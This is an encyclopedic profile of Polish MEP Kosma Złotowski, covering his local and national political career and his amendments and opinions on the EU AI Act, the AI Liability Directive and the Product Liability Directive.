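# Kosma Złotowski: political career and work on EU artificial intelligence law

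## Career in Bydgoszcz, Warsaw and Brussels up to 2024

Kosma Złotowski (born 14 January 1964) is a Polish politician of Law and Justice (PiS), a national-conservative party, and has been a member of the European Parliament since 2014. Before that he was mayor of his home city, Bydgoszcz in northern Poland, and held seats in both chambers of the Polish parliament. In the European Parliament he belongs to the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), PiS's political group there. He negotiated for the group on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and later wrote a committee opinion that called for rejecting a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. The European Commission withdrew the liability proposal in 2025.

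Most accounts of the AI Act focus on the two members who led Parliament's work on it. Złotowski took positions to their right in the negotiations, so his files help show what conservatives objected to in European AI regulation and how far they succeeded. AI has never been his main job. *Kosma Złotowski*, his official European Parliament profile, lists him as a full member of the transport committee and only a substitute on the committees that handled the AI files. He is also a quaestor, one of five members who handle administrative matters that concern their colleagues.

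### Bydgoszcz

Złotowski studied Polish philology at the University of Warsaw and much later, in 2004, earned an MBA from Dominican University in Chicago. He has also worked as a journalist, but neither his official profile nor EveryPolitician's *Kosma Złotowski*, an entry in an open database of politicians, lists the publications he worked for or the years.

His first party was the Centre Agreement, which Jarosław Kaczyński, later the leader of PiS, founded in 1990. Złotowski belonged to it until 1999. EveryPolitician also lists the Polish Christian Democratic Agreement and the Conservative People's Party among his affiliations. Parties on the Polish right often split and merged in those years, so belonging to several of them was less of a political change than it may seem. He joined PiS in 2002.

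Złotowski became mayor on 15 July 1994, aged 30. Polish voters did not yet elect mayors directly, so the city council elected in that year's local elections chose him and the board that ran the city with him. He needed the council's continuing support to stay in office.

He was mayor for a year and four days. On 19 July 1995 the council dismissed Złotowski and one of his deputies, Grzegorz Schreiber, with the votes of the Democratic Left Alliance (SLD) and the Freedom Union (UW), according to Aldona Chlewicka's chronicle of that year in *Kronika Bydgoska* (1996), the yearbook of the local history society Towarzystwo Miłośników Miasta Bydgoszczy. The SLD had grown out of the old communist party and the UW was a liberal party with roots in the Solidarity opposition, so former adversaries voted together against a mayor from the anti-communist right. Another deputy, Stefan Pastuszewski, offered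 his resignation, but the council refused it.

Chlewicka names the parties but no grievance, so the reason for the dismissal is unclear. In September two groups of councillors, the City League and the Independent Councillors' Club, formed an alliance called the Coalition for the City. On 26 October the council elected Henryk Sapalski, whom Chlewicka describes as the centre-right candidate. Pastuszewski stayed on as a deputy mayor. These events count against reading the dismissal as a simple takeover by the left.

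The same chronicle covers Złotowski's last months in office. In February he presented 14 newly appointed heads of city departments. That spring the council decided to privatise 11 kindergartens, with guarantees of some of the teachers' rights, after a joint commission of trade unions and the municipality had dealt with the matter. Unemployment in Bydgoszcz stood at 12.1% in April. On 1 June the city's board sold 60% of the municipal cleaning company to a foreign firm, Lobbe. Sales of this kind were common in Polish cities at the time, so they are little evidence of a personal programme.

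### The Sejm, the Senate and the lost races

Złotowski entered national politics at the parliamentary election of 21 September 1997, when he won a seat in the Sejm, the lower house, for Solidarity Electoral Action. This alliance, which the Solidarity trade union had built with several right-wing parties, came first and formed a government. Turnout was 47.9%, according to the election study *Wybory parlamentarne 1997* (2018). Some English-language biographies mistakenly place his 1997 seat in the Senate, the upper house. His only Senate term ran from 2005 to 2007, and EveryPolitician also lists two separate Sejm memberships.

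His term ended in 2001, when Solidarity Electoral Action lost all its seats. The next year he headed a PiS list for Bydgoszcz city council and won a seat, which he held until October 2005. He also ran for his old job as mayor, which was now directly elected, but did not reach the second round. The table lists his votes in the five elections he contested between 2002 and 2007.

| Year | Contest | Votes | Result |
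| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | Bydgoszcz city council, 1st district | 1,112 | Won |
| 2002 | Mayor of Bydgoszcz | 8,994 (10.99%) | Lost, third place |
| 2004 | European Parliament, Kuyavian-Pomeranian constituency | 4,264 | Lost |
| 2005 | Senate, Bydgoszcz constituency | 59,986 | Won |
| 2007 | Senate, Bydgoszcz constituency | 86,750 | Lost |

As the last two rows show, he gained almost 27,000 votes between 2005 and 2007 but still lost his seat. Higher turnout explains much of this. Across Poland, turnout rose from about 41% in 2005 to about 54% in 2007, when an early election became a contest between PiS and the liberal-conservative Civic Platform, and Civic Platform gained more from the extra voters. The voting system added to this effect. Bydgoszcz elected two senators and each voter could support two candidates, so a party slightly ahead across the constituency could take both seats.

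*Voting Results for Candidates* for 2005, from Poland's national electoral commission (PKW), lists Złotowski as the PiS candidate and gives him 1,036 votes from 4,184 valid ballots (24.8%) in the municipality of Solec Kujawski. PKW's results for 2007 give him 7,409 votes from 37,757 valid ballots (19.6%) in the whole of Bydgoszcz county. The 2005 figure covers too small an area to measure a swing against the county figure. Each percentage is his share of valid ballots, and many voters could have backed a second candidate as well.

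He served in the Senate from October 2005 to November 2007. The other senator from Bydgoszcz was Radosław Sikorski, later Poland's foreign minister. After his defeat, Złotowski ran for mayor again in 2010, when the National Electoral Commission (PKW) listed him as a candidate, aged 46. He lost that race too, and returned to Warsaw in 2011 as a PiS member of the Sejm.

EveryPolitician dates Złotowski's second period in the Sejm from 8 November 2011 to 27 May 2014. It ended two days after the European election, in which he won a seat in the constituency where he had lost ten years earlier. The election study *Wybory do PE 2014* (2018) gives turnout as 23.8% and the number of candidates as 1,279, or about 25 for each of Poland's 51 seats. Złotowski took his seat on 1 July 2014 and won re-election in 2019 for a term that ran until July 2024.

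### How a file moves through the European Parliament

Most of what Złotowski has done on technology took place in committees, and the weight of it depends on which role he had.

An EU law normally begins with a Commission proposal. Parliament refers it to a lead committee, or occasionally to two joint lead committees, as with the AI Act. The political groups then compete to appoint the rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's text and leads the negotiations on it. They bid with points allotted in proportion to their size, so larger groups get more of the important files. The ECR had between 60 and 70 of Parliament's 705 members for most of the 2019–2024 term, so it had to choose its files with some care.

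Each of the other groups can appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow the legislation and negotiate on the group's behalf. The rapporteur publishes a draft, and members propose amendments, sometimes thousands. The rapporteur and the shadows then meet to merge what they can into compromise texts. The committee votes, and the full Parliament can then confirm or change the result. Parliament's negotiators, led by the rapporteur, then work out a final version with the Council, which represents the national governments. Both institutions must approve it before it becomes law.

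A shadow rapporteur takes part in the negotiations but has no veto. If the rapporteur can find a majority elsewhere, a shadow from a smaller group may win very few concessions. Any committee member can table amendments, so the number a member has signed is a very poor measure of influence. It is more useful to look at which ideas reached the compromise texts and whether another group was also pushing for them.

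Other committees with an interest in the proposal can send the lead committee an opinion, usually in the form of amendments. Each committee appoints a rapporteur for its opinion and votes on it. The lead committee has to consider the opinion but can reject all of it.

Substitute members can do nearly all of this work, including speaking in committee, tabling amendments and serving as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs, but they vote only when a full member from their group is absent. This lets a small group put someone with relevant interests on a file without giving up a full seat on another committee.

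### His posts and his other digital files

Złotowski was a full member of the transport and tourism committee (TRAN). He became a substitute in the legal affairs committee (JURI) in 2015 and in the internal market and consumer protection committee (IMCO) in 2020. JURI deals with civil liability, and IMCO handles much of the EU's law on online services and product rules. These two substitute seats, more than his full one, led him into AI law. He also became co-treasurer of the ECR group in 2016.

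From 2020 to 2022 he also sat on Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age. Special committees study a subject for a limited time and cannot amend legislation. This one held hearings and produced a broad report on AI policy, which Parliament adopted in May 2022. By then the standing committees were already working on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed a year earlier, so members mostly used the special committee to learn the subject and try out arguments.

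Before 2024, he did most of his other digital work in IMCO. He tabled amendments to the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law that sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content and puts extra duties on the largest platforms. He also worked on the common charger directive, also from 2022, which made USB-C the standard charging port for phones, tablets and other small devices sold in the EU. In addition, he worked on the committee's report on consumer protection in video games, which covered issues such as in-game purchases and the protection of children. Parliament adopted the report as a non-binding resolution in January 2023.

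Złotowski was himself the rapporteur for a report on obstacles to trade between EU countries other than tariffs and taxes, which Parliament adopted in February 2022. A typical case is a firm that may legally sell a product or service at home but needs a second certificate, or must meet an extra national requirement, to sell it in another EU country. In the report, Parliament urged the Commission and national governments to enforce existing rules. This was another own-initiative report, meaning that Parliament gave its view without a legislative proposal before it, and it did not require any company or government to change anything.

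Still, this file is the best guide among these to his own priorities, because as rapporteur he chose the starting text instead of reacting to someone else's as a shadow rapporteur. It also shows that a conservative wary of new regulation can want more action from Brussels, at least when that means removing national rules that hinder trade.

### Candidate for President of the Parliament

The single market came up again when the ECR chose Złotowski as its candidate in the January 2022 election for President of the European Parliament. Parliament elects its President for two and a half years, so it holds a vote midway through each parliamentary term.

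Złotowski told his colleagues, "I do not pretend to have an easy chance of winning this race," according to the ECR Group. He complained that Parliament had become an ideological battleground and sought attention by attacking elected governments in the member states. He wanted it to concentrate on improving the single market, managing migration and dealing with rising energy prices. He also said that he heard growing frustration with Parliament's direction in private conversations, though this cannot be verified.

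At the time of the complaint, PiS governed Poland, and Parliament's majority accused it of undermining the independence of the courts. In October 2021 Parliament had sued the Commission for failing to use a new rule that made EU money conditional on respect for the rule of law. Złotowski saw this as interference with a government that Polish voters had chosen. Parliament's majority thought that it was defending obligations Poland had accepted when it joined the EU, and that winning an election did not release a government from them.

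The ECR's two chairmen presented the candidacy somewhat differently. Ryszard Legutko, also of PiS, spoke of the group's identity and heritage, while Raffaele Fitto of Italy hoped to attract members from outside the group who wanted a change of policy. The ECR held fewer than a tenth of the seats, so its candidate would have needed many votes from other groups to win.

Złotowski withdrew from the election for President of the European Parliament before the voting began. On 18 January 2022 Roberta Metsola, a Maltese member of the centre-right European People's Party, won in the first round with 458 of the 616 valid votes. Later that day Parliament elected Roberts Zīle of Latvia, an ECR colleague of Złotowski, as a vice-president.

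## The AI Act: what he proposed and what became law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In Parliament, IMCO and the civil liberties committee, LIBE, led work on the proposal. Their rapporteurs were, respectively, Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats and Dragoş Tudorache of the liberal group Renew. Złotowski was the ECR's shadow rapporteur in IMCO. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member, held the same role in LIBE, so Złotowski was not solely responsible for the group's gains and losses.

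### The risk tiers

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. They include systems for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider, the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system, which the final Act calls the deployer, has lighter duties. The use of chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed.

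Most AI falls into none of these groups. According to the *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), "the vast majority of systems" face no requirements under the Act. The final law also has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the 2021 proposal lacked. Since most of the cost comes from the high-risk class, much of the argument in Parliament was about which systems belonged in it.

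### The 272 amendments

Parltrack, which republishes parliamentary records, lists Złotowski's amendments in *272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)*. There are 81 in JURI from March 2022, 77 in TRAN from May and 114 in the joint IMCO and LIBE procedure from June. Only the 114 went to the committees that wrote Parliament's text. Members tabled more than 3,300 amendments there, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022), so his share was about 3.5%.

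The total overstates how many separate ideas he had, because he tabled many amendments two or three times in different committees. Parltrack also lists some of the same amendments under another member's name, which suggests that the two members signed them jointly, so his name on an amendment doesn't prove that he drafted it. The amendments he repeated give some idea of what he cared about most.

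Parltrack also prints deleted and inserted words together without marking which is which. For example, a fine reduced from 30 million to 15 million euros appears as "3015 000 000". New articles and outright deletions are easy to read, but small wording changes are sometimes ambiguous.

### Amendments that lighten duties

Amendment 1444, which he tabled in all three procedures, would probably have changed the Act more than anything else on the list. It would have removed high-risk status from any system whose output is a recommendation that a human must turn into a decision. It covered regulated products as well as the uses listed in the annex, so software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor could also have lost high-risk status.

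There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since a person remains answerable for the decision and EU data protection law already treats solely automated decisions more strictly. But much of the AI used in hiring, lending and public administration is advisory, so the rule could have exempted much of the high-risk class. People also tend to defer to a machine's advice. The Commission's proposal calls this "automation bias" in its article on human oversight, but Amendment 1444 includes no test of whether the person actually reviews the recommendation.

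Amendment 2284 leaves a general-purpose AI system outside the Act until a person or company puts it to a regulated use, and then treats them as the provider. If a bank built a loan-scoring tool on another company's language model, the bank would carry the provider's duties. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, had put an almost identical article into a compromise text that November.

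The argument for this approach is that nobody can judge a tool's risk without knowing its use. But the bank did not train the model and may be unable to examine its data or repair its faults. Złotowski's Amendment 717 says that suppliers should cooperate with the firms that build on their systems, but it leaves the details to written agreements. A small firm would have little bargaining power in negotiating these with a large supplier. The final law instead requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the firms that build on them and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

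TRAN amendment 218 would have applied the human oversight requirements only where they had "a proven added value" for health, safety and fundamental rights, measured by more accurate results. This test is narrow because a human overseer may also be there to stop a system operating in conditions its designers did not foresee, a benefit that may not appear in average accuracy. In the lead committees, Złotowski put the idea only into recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but impose no duties. The final Act has no such test and requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

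In Amendment 2691, he also tried to delete the right of the authorities that check AI systems to see source code, and to have companies provide testing facilities instead. This would protect trade secrets, and inspectors can often learn more from a machine-learning system's behaviour than from its code. But it would also make inspectors depend on facilities supplied by the company they are inspecting.

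Złotowski temporarily got part of what he wanted on source code. Parliament's position of June 2023, published in the Official Journal as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), allowed access to the trained models and their parameters, rather than the source code, after other checks had failed. The final Act restored access to source code, but only as a last resort.

Złotowski wanted to exclude fraud detection and credit checks for small purchases from the high-risk list. He also wanted to add AI that sets insurance premiums or assesses claims, except for low-value property insurance. The final list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, and its credit scoring entry exempts financial fraud detection.

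### Amendments that add protection

Five other amendments concern the people on whom AI is used. The table compares them with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Subject | His amendment | Adopted Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice (1147) | Users of any AI system that assesses people, makes recommendations to them or affects their access to services must tell them | Applies only to listed high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people |
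| Explanation (1149) | Comes with the decision and covers the personal data behind it | Comes on request and covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Public registration (2254) | Public authorities register every use of any AI system | Public authorities register their use of most listed high-risk systems |
| Live face recognition (1271) | Police may not use it to find criminal suspects | Police may use it to find suspects in listed serious crimes, under conditions |
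| Human rights assessment (2081) | Optional for users of listed high-risk systems | Compulsory for public bodies and some private users |

In the first four rows, he asked for more than the law now provides. Under Amendment 1149, a person who received no explanation could request one, and the deployer would have to respond within seven days. If the request failed, the person could complain to the national authority. The amendment makes an exception for policing where secrecy is necessary and proportionate.

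Face recognition is the clearest example of Złotowski, a conservative, proposing tighter limits on the police. The Commission's proposal banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, except to find victims, prevent imminent threats and trace suspects in serious crimes. In Amendment 1271, Złotowski proposed deleting the exception for suspects, as he had earlier in JURI. He kept the other two exceptions and added one for missing people, especially minors and those with conditions that affect memory or communication. Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for a complete ban. In the negotiations that followed, the governments won back exceptions, including the one for suspects.

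The human rights assessment is much weaker. Amendment 2081 lists what the assessment "shall include" but provides only that users of high-risk systems "may" carry one out, so an organisation worried about the result could skip it.

### A hiring example

Suppose a retailer has 400 applicants for a job. Software ranks them from their CVs, and a manager reads the top 20 applications and decides whom to interview.

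The Commission's proposal classifies this software as high-risk because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses. Amendment 1444 would exclude it, since it only makes a recommendation and the manager decides. The provider would then not have to meet the high-risk duties on training data, record-keeping and oversight. The applicants would also lose the explanation in Amendment 1149, which covers only high-risk systems. That amendment refers to decisions made "with the assistance of" such a system, yet Amendment 1444 would remove most systems that assist with decisions from the high-risk class.

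The notice in Amendment 1147 would still apply, because it covers AI systems of any risk level. A rejected applicant could learn that software had assessed the CV, but would have no right under the Act to learn what part the software played in the decision. In practice, the ranking determined the outcome for the 380 people whose applications the manager never read.

TRAN amendment 307 would also have listed only systems meant for "the sole purpose of" recruitment. General personnel software with a ranking function might have been left off the list for that reason alone.

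The adopted Act has an exemption too, but a narrower one. VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version*, a Portuguese law firm's edition of the regulation, contains the rule in Article 6(3). A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
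- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

In the recitals, the European Union explains the last condition by saying that the output's possible impact is "very low". Software that puts CVs into a common format could qualify, but a ranking that determines which CVs the manager reads has far more influence.

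The ranking software also fails because a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The retailer would therefore have to tell applicants about the software, and a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation. These duties have not yet begun. After a 2026 revision of the Act, listed high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, according to *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, a note by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

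Złotowski was not the only one who wanted some exemption. The Council's December 2022 text excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament's June 2023 text required a significant risk of harm. The final rule developed from these versions, so crediting him with it would be an overstatement.

In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, asked legislators to remove even the narrower exemptions, because developers would decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. According to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*, Parliament's legal office also criticised the exemptions during the negotiations, but the leading members kept them. These objections apply with more force to Amendment 1444, though they were not aimed at it. The amendment has no separate test of harm and no exception for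 profiling, whereas the final Act has both and requires companies that use the exemption to document their reasoning.

### Fines

Złotowski proposed halving the maximum fines. The Commission had proposed up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious infringements. JURI amendment 890 lowers this to €15 million or 3%, and amendments 891 and 894 halve the maximum fines in the lower tiers.

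The final law raised the top fine to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but it also moved some infringements to a lower tier. The table gives the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, for which the percentage always exceeds the fixed amount. For example, 6% is €120 million, while the corresponding fixed amount is €30 million.

| Infringement | Commission proposal | His amendments | Final Act |
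| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using a banned practice | €120 million | €60 million | €140 million |
| Breaking the rules on training data for high-risk AI | €120 million | €60 million | €60 million |
| Breaking other duties for high-risk AI | €80 million | €40 million | €60 million |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €40 million | €20 million | €20 million |

The final law's maximum fine for banned practices is more than twice what Złotowski proposed. His amendments would have given the same result as the final law for this company on training data and misleading information.

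That is not good evidence of influence. Parltrack lists these cuts only in JURI, which was advising the lead committees. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2022), an October draft compromise, cut the two lower tiers to exactly the figures he had wanted, but it attributes this to amendments from the EPP and Renew. It also raised the fine for banned practices to €40 million or 7% and rejected his proposal that a company already fined under data protection law should face no further penalty under the AI Act.

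The final Act set lower maximum fines for small companies than his amendments would have. He kept the rule that the maximum is the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could have been fined up to €15 million. The final Act applies the lower of the two to small and medium-sized firms, so the same firm could be fined at most €700,000, or 7% of its turnover.

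### What reached the compromise texts

The October 2022 draft deals with 14 of his amendments on confidentiality, penalties and final provisions. It marks nine as covered by the compromise and five as fallen, but the text does not always include what a "covered" amendment asked for. For example, he had asked the Commission to look for real gaps in car safety law before adding AI requirements for vehicles. The draft marks one of these requests as covered, yet the article on vehicle approval does not require the Commission to do so.

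Like Złotowski, TRAN wanted to avoid double regulation. In its opinion (European Parliament, 2022), the committee aimed to spare transport companies conflicting obligations under the AI Act and the laws of their own sector.

Some of his wording ended up in the law. The Commission wanted training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for a large dataset. He proposed adding "to the best extent possible", and the final Act has the same phrase. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, in nearly the words of his JURI amendment 458. He did not necessarily cause these changes, because the Council's text also contained both, and the governments had far more bargaining power than a shadow rapporteur from a small group.

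### Statements and votes

IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint text on 11 May 2023, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. In an ECR Group statement that day, *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*, Złotowski welcomed the inclusion of ECR proposals such as regulatory sandboxes and help for small firms. Sandboxes let companies test AI systems under supervision before selling them.

The Commission had already included sandboxes in its 2021 proposal, so the claim about them needs some qualification. Parltrack's text of his two sandbox amendments in the lead committees matches the Commission's wording, so he probably only deleted a few words. Parliament did strengthen the scheme. The Commission had left sandboxes optional, and the final Act requires every member state to ensure that at least one exists. The ECR supported that change, as did larger groups.

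Złotowski also argued that a shorter working week would be realistic only if people became more productive, and that AI tools could help with that. He complained of "extreme views" and calls to distrust the technology. He did not say whose, but seven weeks earlier the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He hoped the legislation would address such worries and expected it to need updating.

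The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. In the ECR Group's statement *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations*, Złotowski said that technology "will always move faster than we can control it" but that consumers needed protection and companies and public institutions needed a framework of accountability. He called the text a good starting point for further amendments, especially to strengthen innovation. In the same statement, Rooken opposed any facial recognition in public spaces, which went further than Złotowski's amendments.

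Parliament approved the final Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. It is unclear how Złotowski voted. His 2023 statements would fit a vote in favour, but they concerned an earlier text. Negotiators had since restored access to source code and the police exception for suspects, both of which he had tried to delete. He later used the Act to argue against new liability rules for AI.

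## The AI Liability Directive: the case for rejecting it

Złotowski had worked on liability for AI well before he opposed new rules on it. In 2020 Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on who should pay when AI causes harm. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP, was the rapporteur in JURI, and Parltrack lists Złotowski as the ECR's shadow rapporteur. His amendments then were much more favourable to victims than his later ones.

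### The 2020 resolution

Parliament adopted the resolution in October 2020, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. Parliament wanted strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken every reasonable care. They would also need insurance, as car owners do. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some financial losses. Operators of other AI would not be liable if they could prove they were not at fault.

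Złotowski's own proposals are in Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2014(INL)*. He wrote that technology "must not come at the expense of protecting users from damage", and that users needed to be sure of adequate insurance and a clear legal route to compensation. He wanted to stop producers from excluding their liability by contract, even in sales to other businesses or public authorities. He also opposed giving AI legal personality, because the producer or deployer can and should answer for the damage.

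The draft resolution capped compensation for death or injury at €10 million. Złotowski's amendment seems to have changed "up to" to "not less than", though Parltrack's copy is ambiguous. A minimum payment of €10 million for every injury would be odd, so he may have meant that the cap could be no lower than that. Parliament kept a cap but reduced it to €2 million.

One of the 23 amendments resembles his later position. In it, he asked for an analysis and consultation with the member states before the EU legislated on responsibility for AI.

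### What the directive would have done

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. It left out the strict liability that Parliament had requested and instead tried to make it easier for victims to prove ordinary claims, which require them to show fault.

Suppose a bank buys a lending system from a software company. The system rejects a woman's loan application without any employee reviewing it, and she loses the deposit on a flat. She suspects the system penalises career breaks because few people in its training data had taken one. To win damages from the software company, she would normally have to prove that the company was at fault, that she suffered a loss and that the fault caused the loss. The evidence is in data and records she has never seen. The European Commission discussed this "black box" problem in its proposal.

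First, the directive let a claimant ask a court to order disclosure if a company refused her request for evidence about a high-risk AI system. She needed enough facts to make her claim plausible. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.

The second was a rebuttable presumption of causality. *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes this as a presumed causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output. If the records showed that the company never ran the bias checks on its training data that the AI Act requires, she would still struggle to prove that this failure produced her rejection. The court would presume that it did if this was reasonably likely. The company could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that her existing debts would have led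 to a rejection anyway. She would still have to prove that the rejection caused her loss.

According to the German think tank cep, the proposal left the definition of fault and the types of damage to national law, so it would not have helped her in a country that does not compensate this kind of financial loss. It also excluded claims where the AI had only provided information for a decision. Złotowski had wanted a similar distinction in the AI Act.

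Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, the victim must by contrast show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. AI and other software now count as products, according to *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird.

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
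| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of the claim | Fault | A defect, with no need to prove fault |
| Who can claim | People, companies and other organisations | People |
| Harm covered | Whatever national law compensates | Death, injury, damage to property, loss of data |
| Help with evidence | Disclosure for high-risk AI, presumption of causality | Disclosure, presumptions of defect and causality |

A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot could therefore claim under the Product Liability Directive. The woman in the loan example could not, because she lost money but suffered no injury and no damage to her property or data.

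### The draft opinion and the replies to it

Złotowski was IMCO's rapporteur for its opinion on the proposal by 24 September 2024, the date of his conflict-of-interest declaration for the role, *Oświadczenie o świadomości konfliktów interesów* (Złotowski, 2024). In November he also became the ECR's shadow rapporteur in JURI, the lead committee. He presented his draft opinion to IMCO on 28 January 2025. In it, he proposed no amendments to the Commission's text and asked JURI to propose rejecting all of it.

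Złotowski wrote that the adoption of the directive "at this stage is premature and unnecessary", as quoted in BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. He thought that the EU should first see how the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive worked. He also argued that the Commission had no market data and had relied on hypothetical scenarios in its impact assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*.

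Others had also found weaknesses in that assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, had called it "positive with reservations" in *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament's research service criticised its thin analysis of policy options, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*. But although the research service shared Złotowski's doubts about the evidence, it wanted to broaden the law rather than reject it.

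Svenja Hahn, a German member of Renew, supported him in the January debate. She said there was "no known case" that existing law would not cover, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. But people who cannot get the evidence for a claim often don't sue, so there would be few known cases even if the law had a gap.

Waiting for results will also take a long time. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The new rules cover only products that reach the market after the deadline, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026) explains. The AI Act's main duties for listed high-risk systems start a year after that. This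 later start also helps Złotowski's case, because many claims under the AI Liability Directive would have depended on breaches of those duties.

His claim that the directive was unnecessary is harder to defend. Authorities can fine a company under the AI Act, but the fine does not compensate the person the company harmed. The Product Liability Directive provides compensation, but only for certain kinds of harm. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* gives discrimination as an example of the additional harms the AI Liability Directive was supposed to cover.

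Parliament's research service published a study of the directive, requested by JURI, on 19 September 2024, before Złotowski wrote his draft. The study proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file. It also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended turning the directive into a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state.

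Parliament published a second study in July 2025, too late for IMCO's vote. According to Inside Privacy, the study found that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and proposed strict liability for providers and deployers. That contradicts Złotowski's view that existing law was enough. But it doesn't support the Commission's proposal either, because victims would not need help proving fault under strict liability.

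Złotowski's third argument was about cost. "New legislation will be detrimental to business," he told the committee. According to Digital Policy Alert, the opinion also warned of burdens on national courts and of "predatory litigation". The American business lobby AmCham EU made a similar case in *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), published on the day of the debate, which warned that overlapping rules would hinder innovation.

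Voss replied that companies already faced "27 different liability laws in the Member States" and that common rules could make things easier for them. The Commission had made the same point about small firms, which often lack in-house lawyers and have little capital to cover a claim. In a 2020 survey, companies ranked liability among the top three barriers to using AI, according to the European Parliament's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022).

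The directive would have added common rules on evidence to the 27 national laws without replacing them, which weakens Voss's argument. cep notes that countries could also have kept or introduced rules more favourable to claimants. A company selling across Europe would still have needed to know each country's law on fault and damage. Voss himself was ready to consider dropping the proposal if it added no value.

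The worry about litigation is partly reasonable, because a company that had done nothing wrong might still have had to search its records, hand over documents and pay lawyers. But a claimant would have needed a plausible case to get disclosure, and would have had to establish fault before the presumption of causality applied. The directive would therefore not have made companies pay damages merely because someone blamed their AI.

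The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive because it would extend consumers' rights in disputes. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, had also welcomed better rights for victims in its paper *Artificial intelligence liability directive*. These supporters saw the burden of proof as the problem, because a right to damages is of little use to someone who cannot obtain the evidence.

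### His amendments to the Product Liability Directive

In 2025 Złotowski cited the revised Product Liability Directive as a reason not to adopt another law, although two years earlier he had tried to weaken that directive considerably. He and Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak colleague, were the ECR's shadow rapporteurs on it. Parltrack's *Activities of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2022/0302(COD)* lists 61 amendments. The table compares some of them with the adopted law.

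| Subject | His amendment | Adopted directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone software (69, 187) | Exempt | Covered |
| Software from very small firms (188) | Exempt for five years | Covered |
| Source code (338) | Defendants never have to disclose it | No such ban |
| Defendant withholds evidence after a court order (361) | No presumption against the defendant | Court presumes that the product was defective |
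| Cases too complex for the claimant to prove (391) | Presumption only for high-risk AI | Presumption possible for any product |
| Loss of personal data files (230) | Not covered | Covered |

Amendment 69 would also have excluded "new innovative software" without defining the term, so almost any AI company could have claimed to make it. Under Amendment 303, a product is not defective if its software has bugs "of a type that the public at large should expect".

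Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)* also lists Amendment 69 under Jurzyca's name, so Złotowski may not have drafted it. The Social Democrats wanted the opposite. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, one of their shadow rapporteurs, proposed explicitly naming standalone software as a product, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2022/0302(COD)*.

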